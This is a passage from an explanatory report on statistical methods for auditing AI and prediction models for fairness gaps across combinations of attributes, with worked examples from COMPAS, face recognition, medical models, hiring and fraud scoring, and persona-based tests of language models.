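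Cherian and Candès's proof also requires the auditor to know in advance the overall rate with which the groups are compared, but auditors usually have to estimate it. The procedure still seems to work with an estimated rate. In 1,000 trials on California census data, using models that predicted income, they set a 10 percent limit on the share of false flags. The share stayed well below that limit for every sample size from 100 to 3,200, including in two tasks that broke the proof's assumptions.

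They also applied the procedure to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They divided 6,781 people into dozens of groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged younger Black defendants, but it also flagged nearly every other group under 25, which suggests that the tool overestimates young people's risk more generally.

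Cherian and Candès then compared groups by how often people labeled high-risk reoffended. The procedure flagged three groups for whom the label was less reliable than average: women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem even if none is a false alarm.

### How large must a gap be to count?

With enough records, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand. The method calculates a lower limit for the gap. If the tolerance is 5 points and the lower limit is 7, the audit certifies a violation. If the lower limit is 2, the audit has shown that a gap exists but not that it exceeds 5 points.

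Tang and colleagues also offer tests for early screening that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms when a gap is close to the tolerance.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to flag a group falsely or to give false assurance that the model works well for it. Cherian and Candès consider false assurance more harmful, so they use the stricter family-wise standard only for assurances. Tang and colleagues point out that a false finding of a violation can be costly for an organization and its regulator. Both positions are reasonable, because the harm from a false flag depends on what follows it. A false flag does little harm if it only leads to more testing, but the auditor needs stronger evidence if the flag would lead to a fine or the withdrawal of a useful medical tool.

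### Limits that hold for every group at once

Auditors often look at the results first and then ask about the group that looks worst. Ordinary confidence intervals are misleading when the group is chosen this way. Cherian and Candès calculate limits that remain valid because they hold for all the groups at once.

Their method needs only the model's predictions and the real outcomes for people who were not in its training data. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result varies by chance by resampling the same records:

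1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the records at random, allowing some records to appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every group, calculate how far its gap in the new dataset is from its gap in the original data, and give less weight to small groups.
3. Record the largest weighted difference.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and find the value that 95 percent of the recorded differences do not exceed.
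5. For each group, convert that value back into percentage points by undoing the weighting, and subtract it from the measured gap.

The result is a lower limit for each group's gap. In large samples, there is a 95 percent chance that all these limits are correct at once. Upper limits work the same way and let an auditor certify that a gap is no larger than a certain amount.

The weights are necessary because gaps in tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise determine the margin for every group. But the simplest weights overcorrect. They make the margin for a group with 1 percent of the records 100 times as wide as for a group with 10 percent, although its sampling error is only about 3 times as large. Cherian and Candès rescale the weights so that margins grow in proportion to sampling error down to a chosen group size, which was 1 percent of the records in their experiments. Below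 that size, margins again widen steeply. At 0.1 percent of the records, the margin is 100 times as wide as at 1 percent, so the limits are valid but practically useless.

The method has several other conditions:

- The records must be independent draws from the population of interest. Several audio clips from the same speaker, for example, would not qualify.
- The outcome must have a maximum and minimum. Medical spending would need a cap, unless the auditor tests a finite list of groups.
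- Reasonably simple rules, such as ranges of age or income, must define the groups.

Cherian and Candès tested the method on simulated data with known right answers. The groups were overlapping ranges of one variable, and the limits were supposed to hold for all of them in 90 percent of trials. The next table shows how often the limits did hold for all the groups, and what share of the groups with acceptably low error the audit could certify.

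| Records | All limits correct, simple weights | All limits correct, rescaled | Good groups certified, simple weights | Good groups certified, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 8% | 27% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 26% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

With 400 records or fewer, at least one limit was wrong in 14 to 19 percent of trials instead of 10 percent. Rescaling made the method much more useful at every sample size, but even with 1,600 records it could not certify a quarter of the good groups.

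In another simulation, the model predicted a range for each outcome that was supposed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 records to check 1,275 overlapping groups. They could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2 percent of the time in every group of a certain width, and at least 83.0 percent of the time in every group twice as wide.

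### Searching one half of the data and testing on the other

Some searches have no fixed list of groups to correct for, because the analyst may try several algorithms, change the age bands and follow up on hunches. Testing on held-out data solves this problem because the analyst made all those choices without using them. Cherian and Candès suggest fitting a regression tree to one part of the data, treating each terminal node as a group, and testing those groups on the rest.

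Splitting the data lets the auditor test far fewer groups but leaves fewer people in each. The table compares the smallest detectable gaps for a model with a 20 percent error rate. The last row assumes that the search picks 10 groups and the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests.

| Method | Group of 50 in the full data | Group of 1,000 in the full data |
|---|---|---|
| One group named in advance | 16 points | 3.5 points |
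| Bonferroni for 738 groups | 27 points | 6.1 points |
| Bonferroni for 9.6 million groups | 38 points | 8.5 points |
| Search one half, test 10 groups on the other | 29 points | 6.5 points |

Splitting the data is slightly worse than testing every group on the full data when there are 738 groups, but clearly better when there are millions, provided that the harmed group is among the ten the search selects.

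Held-out data also give a fair estimate of the gap's size. Measuring a gap in the same records that were searched to find it, as Zink and Rose apparently did, exaggerates it, and none of the stricter thresholds corrects this.

Held-out records become less useful as a test when they are reused. If a company repairs its model in response to an audit and checks the repair on the same records, the repair may work only on those records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* avoids this by using data separate from the training records to establish whether a gap is real.

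Auditors of language models can often generate new test cases instead of dividing old ones. Rahul and colleagues repeated their audit of five models with 5,000 new personas. In the more detailed of their two analyses, the three combinations that had stood out most consistently stood out again in all five models. New personas protect against chance findings, but they will share any flaw in the method used to write them.

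### Does recurring in three years do the same job?

Zink and Rose used none of these corrections and relied on groups recurring in all three yearly samples. Recurrence can be a powerful filter. Suppose 738 groups have no real shortfall, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test in any year, independently of the other years. The expected number that pass all three times is:

738 × 0.05³ = 0.09

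Only about one such search in 11 would produce a false survivor.

Zink and Rose's filter offers no such guarantee, because it has no stated error rate for a single year. A group can appear in a tree without passing a significance test, since a tree with eight terminal nodes produces eight groups even if the formula is exactly right for everyone. A group needed to appear in only 10 of the 1,000 trees.

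The years may not be independent either, since Zink and Rose do not say that they excluded people sampled in earlier years. The commercial database covers more than 23 million people, so separate random draws of 1 million would probably share few members, and the effect would be small. But the calculation is sensitive to dependence. If passing in one year raised a group's chance of passing in the next from 5 to 50 percent, the expected number of false survivors would be about 9 instead of 0.09.

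Recurrence also discards real problems. If a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a certain shortfall each year, the chance of detecting it three times in a row is only 51 percent:

0.8³ = 0.51

An analyst could instead combine the three samples and apply one stricter test with the same chance of a false alarm. If the samples contain different people, the combined test would detect the shortfall about 84 percent of the time.

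Recurrence does provide evidence that the shortfall lasts, which a combined test does not. A large shortfall in one year and none in the next two could still produce a significant average, but an insurer would have little reason to act on it.

### What can replace yearly samples for AI models?

Developers may replace a model long before an auditor has three years of data, so the auditor needs other ways to rule out chance and to show that a failure lasts.

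To rule out chance, the auditor can test the same version of the model on new cases. This may take a day for a language model that rates invented applicants, but it takes much longer for a tool whose errors appear only when a patient returns to the hospital or a new employee's work is reviewed.

To see whether a failure lasts, the auditor can test the next version of the model on the groups that the first audit confirmed. Because those groups are named in advance, the auditor doesn't need to correct for every group in the original search. For ten groups of 1,000 people, the smallest detectable gap would be 4.6 points, compared with 6.1 points for a new search of 738 groups.

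The second audit should also use new test cases. Running the same benchmark questions on each version is like sampling the same people every year. If a few oddly worded questions made a group's results look bad the first time, they may do so again, making a quirk of the test look like a lasting fault in the models.

### Audits that change course as they go

Many developers have neither a fixed list of groups nor a large dataset. They try 10 to 50 cases, look at the results, choose the next cases where the model seems weakest, and stop when they are satisfied. Ordinary p-values are not valid when testing is done this way. An auditor who checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 5 percent will eventually raise a false alarm about even an acceptable model.

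Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed tests for this way of working. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds whenever the auditor decides to stop. They set two hypotheses against each other:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the model reaches a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases, set at 5 percent in the experiments.
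- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set number of cases, the auditor's way of choosing groups will settle on ones for which the model misses the target.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis means that a failing group exists. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The evidence works like a series of bets. Suppose the target accuracy is 80 percent, which allows a 20 percent error rate, and the auditor suspects that some group's accuracy is only 60 percent. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Before each case, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it, and bets the whole amount that the model will do badly. The result multiplies the money as follows:

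- wrong answer: 40% ÷ 20% = 2
- right answer: 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75

If the model's accuracy in the group is exactly 80 percent, the auditor neither gains nor loses on average:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

If the model is more accurate than that, the auditor loses money on average. This is true for whichever group the auditor picks, so no strategy can be expected to make money against a model that meets the target everywhere. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5 percent. An auditor who does reach $20 can therefore reject the model's hypothesis. Six wrong answers and four right ones are enough:

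2⁶ × 0.75⁴ = 20.25

The money grows quickly only if the failure is severe. With these bets, the auditor would need roughly 15 cases if the model were wrong for half the group and 29 if it were wrong for 40 percent. If it were wrong for 30 percent, the money would hardly grow.

### Why the audit cannot name the worst group

All the winnings go into the same account. The six wrong answers might include three from older men, two from younger women and one from older women. If the model met its target in all three groups, the auditor would be unlikely to have $20, so at least one of the groups is probably failing. But the total does not show which one, and a group the auditor never tried could be worse than all three. Zhou and colleagues state that their test does not need to find the worst group or measure its accuracy.

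The method needs no Bonferroni correction, however many groups the auditor tries, because it tests a single claim about all of them together.

An auditor who wants to name a group can test the most suspect group on fresh cases. The auditor can also keep a separate account for each group and, with 28 groups, name a group only when its account reaches $560 instead of $20, which amounts to a Bonferroni correction. If the model is wrong half the time in a group, reaching $560 would take about 31 cases from that group, compared with 15 for $20.

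### How well did the adaptive audits work?

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a model's right and wrong answers to 448 difficult science questions. The target accuracy was 85 percent. In the most severe version, the model met the target in biology and physics, but its accuracy in chemistry was 25 to 40 percent. They ran each version 100 times, with at most 250 questions per audit.

The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from each answer which questions the model would probably get wrong. It detected the failure much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. The most successful betting strategies adjusted their odds to the failure rate so far and held some money back so that early losses did not ruin the auditor. An auditor that knew from the start which questions the model was weak on could prove the failure with as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the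 simulated model had no failing group, none of the methods reported one.

The second experiment used a real language model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had checked its output for 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with the experts 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent by category, and 11 categories were below the 83 percent target. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told how accurate the system was in each one. A test with bird photographs gave similar results.

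These results are promising for finding weak spots, but the groups were school subjects, types of information and bird species. None of the experiments involved groups of people defined by several attributes, whose records may be much harder for the auditor's networks to tell apart. The 5 percent minimum also excludes many of the groups that single-attribute reports miss. In the earlier dilution example, older women were 1 percent of patients, so a model could fail half of them and still satisfy the model's hypothesis.

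Passing an adaptive audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully confirm a pass before the auditor has used up the set number of cases, which was 40 in the main experiments. Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor did not find a failing group. In the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a failing group. A pass is evidence about every group above the minimum size only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually, and a developer who tries 40 cases by hand can't be sure of that.

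## What have multi-attribute searches found in prediction models?

Several research teams have run multi-attribute searches on COMPAS, the score of defendants' risk of reoffending that Cherian and Candès also audited. Judges in parts of the United States use it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The software is private, but outsiders can compare its predictions with outcomes because the news organization ProPublica published the scores of thousands of defendants and whether police arrested them again within two years.

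### How bias scan works

Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, tried out a method called bias scan on 6,172 of these defendants. For each subgroup, the method compares two explanations of the outcomes. Either the predictions are right, or the true odds of reoffending are q times the predicted odds for everyone in the subgroup. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The score, a log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better the second explanation fits:

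score = log(q) × number who reoffended − sum of log(1 − p + q × p) over all members

Here p is a member's predicted risk, and q takes the value that makes the score highest. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 people a 20 percent risk and 30 of them reoffend. The predicted odds are 0.25 and the observed odds are 0.43, so the best q is 1.71:

30 × log(1.71) − 100 × log(0.8 + 1.71 × 0.2) = 2.82

The outcomes are about 17 times (e^2.82) as likely under the second explanation. With 1,000 people and the same rates, the score would be ten times as high. For modest gaps, the score is roughly proportional to the subgroup's size times the square of the gap, so a subgroup a quarter as large needs about twice the gap to get the same score. It would need four times the gap under Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure.

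A subgroup in bias scan can include several values of the same attribute, such as "under 25 or over 45". Four attributes with five values each allow (2⁵ − 1)⁴, or 923,521, subgroups. The scan holds all but one attribute fixed, finds the set of values for that attribute that gives the highest score, and repeats this for the other attributes until no change raises the score. A mathematical property of the score makes each step quick. For an attribute with ten values, the computer has to check at most 19 of the 1,023 possible sets, according to *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023), which extended the method.

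The scan can still stop at a high-scoring subgroup that is not the highest, so Boxer and colleagues repeat it from random starting points. This also helps find the pure interactions that tree searches miss. For example, a run that starts with only women can find a problem with older women, even if age makes no difference when men and women are analyzed together.

Zhang and Neill test whether the top score could be due to chance by simulating outcomes in which each defendant reoffends with the predicted probability. They repeat the simulation many times, scan each simulated dataset as they scanned the real one, and compare the real top score with the simulated ones. Every simulated score comes from a full search, so the comparison accounts for the number of subgroups searched.

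They also compared bias scan with a lasso regression that included every combination of two, three or four attributes. They made the predictions wrong for 100 simulated people. The lasso did better when all 100 shared one combination of two or three attributes. When the errors were spread over several related combinations, bias scan detected them about 60 percent of the time and the lasso about 25 percent. The scan can group several values of an attribute, so it can add up weak signals that a regression treats separately.

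### What the scan found in COMPAS

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, so Zhang and Neill first used a logistic regression to convert each score into a probability. They scanned for errors by age, race, sex, number of prior offenses and severity of the charge, then added prior offenses to the regression and scanned again.

| Scan | Group | Defendants | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than five prior offenses | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
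| First | No prior offenses | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Second | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Second | Women charged with misdemeanors who had scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

Neither scan found significant miscalibration by race. The first two groups are defined by prior offenses alone, so a single-attribute report that included prior offenses would have shown both. Separate reports on age and sex would each have shown part of the problem for young men.

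COMPAS is a deployed tool, but the second scan tested the researchers' corrected version of its predictions. The figures for young men and for the 202 women therefore measure the errors that remained after the correction, and COMPAS's own errors for these groups may be different.

The women's score bands look arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a tool would overestimate women's risk at scores of 2, 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. The scan selected, from 1,023 possible sets of bands, the one in which these women's outcomes looked most unlike the predictions. Boxer and colleagues' tables, which use the same records, list 491 women charged with misdemeanors, 26 percent of whom reoffended. Subtracting the women inside the chosen bands, 21 percent of whom reoffended, leaves 289 women with a rate of about 30 percent.

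The p-value of 0.035 allows for this choice, because the simulated searches could also pick odd sets of bands. But Zhang and Neill looked for both overestimates and underestimates. If those count as two tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.025, and the finding is no longer significant. The group's definition also depended on a penalty for complexity, without which it included race and prior offenses as well.

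A more cautious reading is that the corrected model overestimated risk for women charged with misdemeanors by an unknown amount, probably less than 17 points. A report on sex alone would probably have revealed this problem but understated it, because Cherian and Candès found that COMPAS's high-risk label was less reliable for women in general.

Results on held-out data partly support these findings. Zhang and Neill applied several kinds of models to COMPAS and other datasets, including records on credit, income and police stops, and searched half of each dataset. In the other half, the significant subgroups had smaller errors in the same direction. Zhang and Neill give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap would remain in held-out data.

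One of their credit examples better illustrates a group that a single-attribute report would miss. They fitted their own model to public data on borrowers. For 825 people who used more than 15 percent of their credit limit and had made at least one payment 30–59 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 90 or more days late, the model predicted that 90 percent would fall seriously behind within two years, but 79 percent did. The model had terms for each attribute, which keep its average error for each one close to zero, so separate reports on credit use and each kind of lateness would probably have shown no problem.

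The error also changed which borrowers ranked as riskiest. Of the 496 with the highest predicted risk, 470 belonged to this group before a correction and 286 did afterward.

### Why another fairness measure finds other groups

Bias scan compares predictions with outcomes inside a subgroup. Boxer and colleagues' version, Conditional Bias Scan, compares a subgroup with similar people outside a protected class, for example Black women with other women. It works in four steps:

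1. The auditor chooses a protected class and a fairness measure, such as the false positive rate.
2. A statistical model estimates what the result would be for members of the class if the tool treated them like comparable people outside it. People outside the class who resemble its members count for more.
3. The scan searches the class for the subgroup whose results differ most from these estimates.
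4. The auditor repeats the search on shuffled data to check that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

For COMPAS, Boxer and colleagues treated a score of 5 or more as a high-risk label. They first searched for groups with a high false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend that the tool had labeled high risk. Among Black defendants, the group they found was men.

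| Group | False positive rate | Rate for comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 44% | 19% (other men) | 25 points |
| All Black defendants | 42% | 20% (all other defendants) | 22 points |

A single-attribute report on race would have shown this gap and understated it for Black men by only 3 points. ProPublica had already reported the racial gap. The gap also exists among women. The published counts imply rates of roughly 35 percent for Black women and 24 percent for other women, though rounding could move each figure by about 4 points.

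A second search looked for groups whose members reoffended less often than other people with the same score or label. It found no significant problem for Black defendants. The two measures also gave different results for age. Among people charged with felonies who did not reoffend, the tool had labeled 55 percent of those under 25 high risk, compared with 29 percent of older people. By the second measure, the tool overestimated the risk of older men with up to five prior offenses. Among those labeled high risk, 52 percent of these older men reoffended, compared with 67 percent of younger men with similar records.

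These results are consistent with each other. In the invented example below, a label has the same meaning for both groups, but more of the younger people reoffend.

| | 100 younger people | 100 older people |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Labeled low risk | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
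| False positive rate | 24 of 56, or 43% | 8 of 72, or 11% |

A search based on what the label means would find nothing wrong here, but a search based on false positives would flag the younger group. In simulations by Boxer and colleagues, searches based on false positives flagged subgroups whose members had a higher true risk, even though the predictions for them were accurate.

The auditor has to choose the measure based on the harm. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to be released, while calibration matters to a judge who needs to know what a score means. Both measures use new arrests as a proxy for new offenses, so neither can correct for police arresting some groups more often for the same behavior.

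Estimating what would happen to comparable people is also unreliable when there are few of them. One of the higher-scoring results compared seven Native American men aged 25 or over, one of whom reoffended, with two women, both of whom reoffended.

### Face recognition: from *Gender Shades* to police searches

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of a combination of attributes, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. They compared four groups chosen in advance rather than searching for subgroups. The error rate was as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Reporting error rates by sex and by skin color separately would have shown disparities in both but understated the rate for darker-skinned women.

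The audit led to improvements. In a 2019 follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for this group.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups persist in software that checks whether two photos show the same person. The finding comes from the September results of the U.S. standards agency's tests.

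A British test shows how misleading a single-attribute average can be for a system in use. British police search the Police National Database for faces that match a picture of a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that the database used at the time. Testers searched about 180,000 custody photos for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not among the photos, so any match above the chosen similarity threshold was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the shares of searches with a false match were:

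| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A report on race alone would have understated the rate for Black women by almost half. It would also have suggested a problem for Black men, even though their rate was lower than that of men overall. The people at risk are those whose photos are in the database, because a false match can make them suspects.

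The groups were few and chosen in advance, so the results did not need a large correction for multiple tests. A bigger weakness is the small sample of 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. A rate of 9.9 percent means roughly 58 false matches, and as few as six women could account for all of them. In that case, the evidence would be much weaker than the number of searches suggests.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match but made the software miss more true ones. At that threshold, it found 98 percent of Asian people who were in the database, 91 percent of White people and 87 percent of Black people. The threshold therefore affects both what kind of errors occur and which groups bear them.

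Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the government promised further testing and asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use face recognition. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that the laboratory has also tested the software intended for a new national service.

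### Adding lighting and image quality

*CIFA*, the audit procedure that combines demographic groups with context such as lighting, found larger gaps, but in research models. It reports results for two kinds of neural network that its researchers trained to classify faces as male or female. The table shows the results for the older kind, ResNet-50, on three public datasets.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst group for one contextual attribute | Worst combination |
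|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright images) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurry images) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, a report on context alone would have shown a gap of 6 points, while the worst combination of demographic and contextual attributes was 26 points below average. On CelebA, blurry images did worse than any combination large enough to count, so a single-attribute report would have shown the larger gap. The paper does not list accuracy separately for each race, age or sex, so it is unclear how much of the gaps an ordinary demographic report would have shown.

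The worst groups may be very small. A group could have an accuracy of 65.91 percent with as few as 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. If the true accuracy were 92 percent, only about one in a million groups of that size would score this low, so chance does not explain the whole gap. But the figure is the worst of many, and nobody measured it again on held-out images, so the real gap is probably smaller.

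The researchers then tried to repair the models and repeated the audit. A training method called Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, narrowed the UTKFace gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points. About 3 points of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy, not from better results for the worst group. On CelebA, the same method widened the gap. No repair worked best on every dataset.

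### Chest X-rays and intensive care

In medicine, too, the early evidence came from groups chosen in advance. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models labeled sick patients healthy. This happened more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. The rate was higher still for some combinations, such as Hispanic women. An audit of one attribute at a time would have detected the problem but understated it for these groups. The study used research models, so it did not measure harm in a working hospital.

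Adu Bonsu's *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) covers far more hospitals, but it examines where two models disagree, not where a deployed model fails. Adu Bonsu trained a random forest and a logistic regression to predict which intensive care patients would die in the hospital, then compared the models on about 50,000 admissions, most of them from a database that covers 208 hospitals.

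For each of 158 subgroups, he compared the models' AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A large difference means a hospital's choice of model matters for that subgroup. He combined this difference with the subgroup's death rate into a vulnerability index.

The AUC difference stood out for nine subgroups, and eight of them consisted of heart patients, such as all heart patients, those aged 80 or over, and male heart patients. Only the group of all heart patients was large enough for a reliable conclusion, and a single-attribute report on diagnosis would have found that group. No subgroup met the study's full standard for high priority, even before a correction for multiple tests.

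Even this dataset was large enough for only 75 percent of the groups with one attribute, 31 percent of those with two and none of those with three. In simulated groups of 25 patients where the models did not actually differ, the method still reported a difference 61 percent of the time.

The ranking of subgroups did not replicate in new data either, as their order by vulnerability in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with their order by AUC difference in another. Across the 145 hospitals with at least 50 patients in the test data, the vulnerability index ranged from 0.03 to 0.39. Adu Bonsu takes this as a reason to audit each hospital separately, but some hospitals had so few patients that chance could produce much of the range.

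### A hiring service in use

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. Its staff search the commercial platform TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and draw up a shortlist. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

The final results looked fair to women, who made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. The shortlists looked worse:

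| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was between 0.87 and 0.94 in the three younger age groups, but just under 0.80, the usual American warning level, among people aged 46–55. A report on sex alone would therefore probably have shown a smaller gap, and a report on age alone would have been falsely reassuring, because people aged 46–55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group.

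Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed the kind of audit New York requires. That depends on whether the auditor counts shortlisting or hiring as selection, but New York's table leaves out age, so it would have missed the older women either way.

These were planned comparisons of two attributes, not a search, and they describe the whole service rather than the software alone. The agency does not record which search terms its staff use, and the vendor does not disclose how the platform ranks people. The data also leave out candidates' qualifications and experience, and a quarter of the records do not give the candidate's sex. The gap could therefore come from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates. The same person can appear in many pairings, so the 497,000 entries are weaker evidence than entries for 497,000 different people would be.

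No search of these records could have found what may be the most disadvantaged group. People aged 55 or over make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labor force, but the data contain none of them. They may never have registered, the agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

### Fraud scoring

Independent audits of deployed public systems are still rare, according to Galdón-Clavell. The Dutch student grant algorithm is an exception. Like COMPAS, it was in use when it produced the results that researchers searched. The clustering method described earlier produced three clusters in the 2014 data.

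| Cluster | Students | Labeled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Holstege and colleagues searched for clusters in 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest, where the differences were far larger than chance would produce. This is a stronger check than most of the other searches had. The estimates of migration background come from national statistics for each combination of education, age and distance from parents.

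Only a minority of students in the third cluster had a non-European background, so the cluster is only a rough guide to who was at a disadvantage. If students in the same cluster were equally likely to get a high-risk label whatever their background, the table implies that about 28 percent of students with a non-European background got one, compared with 18 percent of other students.

A report on migration background alone would have shown this gap directly, but the agency did not have that attribute for individual students, much as race was missing from the Medicare search. Separate reports on education, age and distance would mostly have repeated the algorithm's own rules.

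The gap is also in selection rates, not error rates. Holstege and colleagues could not test whether the score was wrong more often for one group than another, because the agency knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students it had investigated.

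## What have multi-attribute audits found in language models?

Small subgroups, missing attributes and unknown outcomes hampered most searches of prediction models. An auditor of a language model can solve the first two problems by making up as many people as the audit needs and specifying their attributes.

### What changes when the auditor writes the test cases

An auditor who writes the test cases can create as many personas with a given combination of attributes as the test needs. The auditor can also assign the attributes independently, so that poor personas are no more likely than rich ones to be old or female, and can change one identity in a description while leaving every other word alone, so that any consistent change in the model's answers is due to that identity. The records from Barcelona's hiring service did not allow this.

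Invented résumés and patients are simpler than real ones, and an audit that uses them can't show how many real people a model harms. Invented people also have no outcomes, so the auditor can compare how a model treats them but usually can't calculate an error rate.

Rahul and colleagues ran the most thorough search of this kind. They wrote 10,000 Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity (3 values), age (5), sexual orientation (4), socioeconomic status (6), religion (6) and caste or community (31). Each persona appears in a short everyday scene, such as a group of people waiting for a ferry. A model then rates the person on 82 items from questionnaires about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. For example, it rates its agreement with the statement "This person is the life of the party."

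The six attributes form 971 pairs of values, such as "woman" with "Muslim". Rahul and colleagues tested 738 of them. They left out pairs of caste and religion, which are linked by design, and 47 pairs of caste and class that had fewer than 50 personas each. Assigning the other attributes independently produced some contradictory personas, such as men described as lesbian. A flag for a contradictory pair may show only that the contradiction affected the model's answers.

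### How addition can look like an interaction

Many audits of language models call a result intersectional if a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues use an invented example to show why this rule is misleading. In it, a model rates a woman 3 points higher than a Hindu man on anxiety, and a Muslim 4 points higher than him on depression.

| Persona | Anxiety | Depression | Distance from the Hindu man |
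|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu woman | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Muslim man | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Muslim woman | +3 | +4 | 5 |

The last distance comes from Pythagoras's theorem:

√(3² + 4²) = 5

The usual rule flags Muslim women because 5 is more than both 3 and 4, even though the model's two separate biases only add together and do not interact.

The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose the model instead rates Muslims 4 points lower on anxiety. Adding the gender and religion effects predicts that a Muslim woman will score 1 point below the Hindu man. If she scores 2.5 points below him, the interaction is 1.5 points, but the rule doesn't flag it because the Muslim man, at 4 points below, is further from the reference.

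Rahul and colleagues' own test, Addis, measures the distance from the additive prediction:

δ = distance between a pair's average answers and the answers that addition predicts

In the table, δ is 0 for Muslim women. In the second example it is 1.5.

The prediction comes from a regression with a separate term for every value of all six attributes and no terms for combinations. All six are necessary because a pair might by chance include more poor personas than usual, and the effect of poverty would then look like an interaction in a regression on only the pair's two attributes. Addis then compares each δ with its values in sign-flipped data, which contain no interactions, and aims for a family-wise error rate of 5 percent.

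### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows which interactions a real language model has, so Rahul and colleagues built test data in which the interactions were known. They started from real answers by three models, kept the effect of each attribute and removed every interaction, so any flag in the resulting 150 datasets is a false alarm. They then added interactions of known size to see how many each method would find.

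| Method | Datasets with a false alarm | False alarms per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, compared with shuffled identities | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual rule, compared with sign-flipped data | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Addis | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

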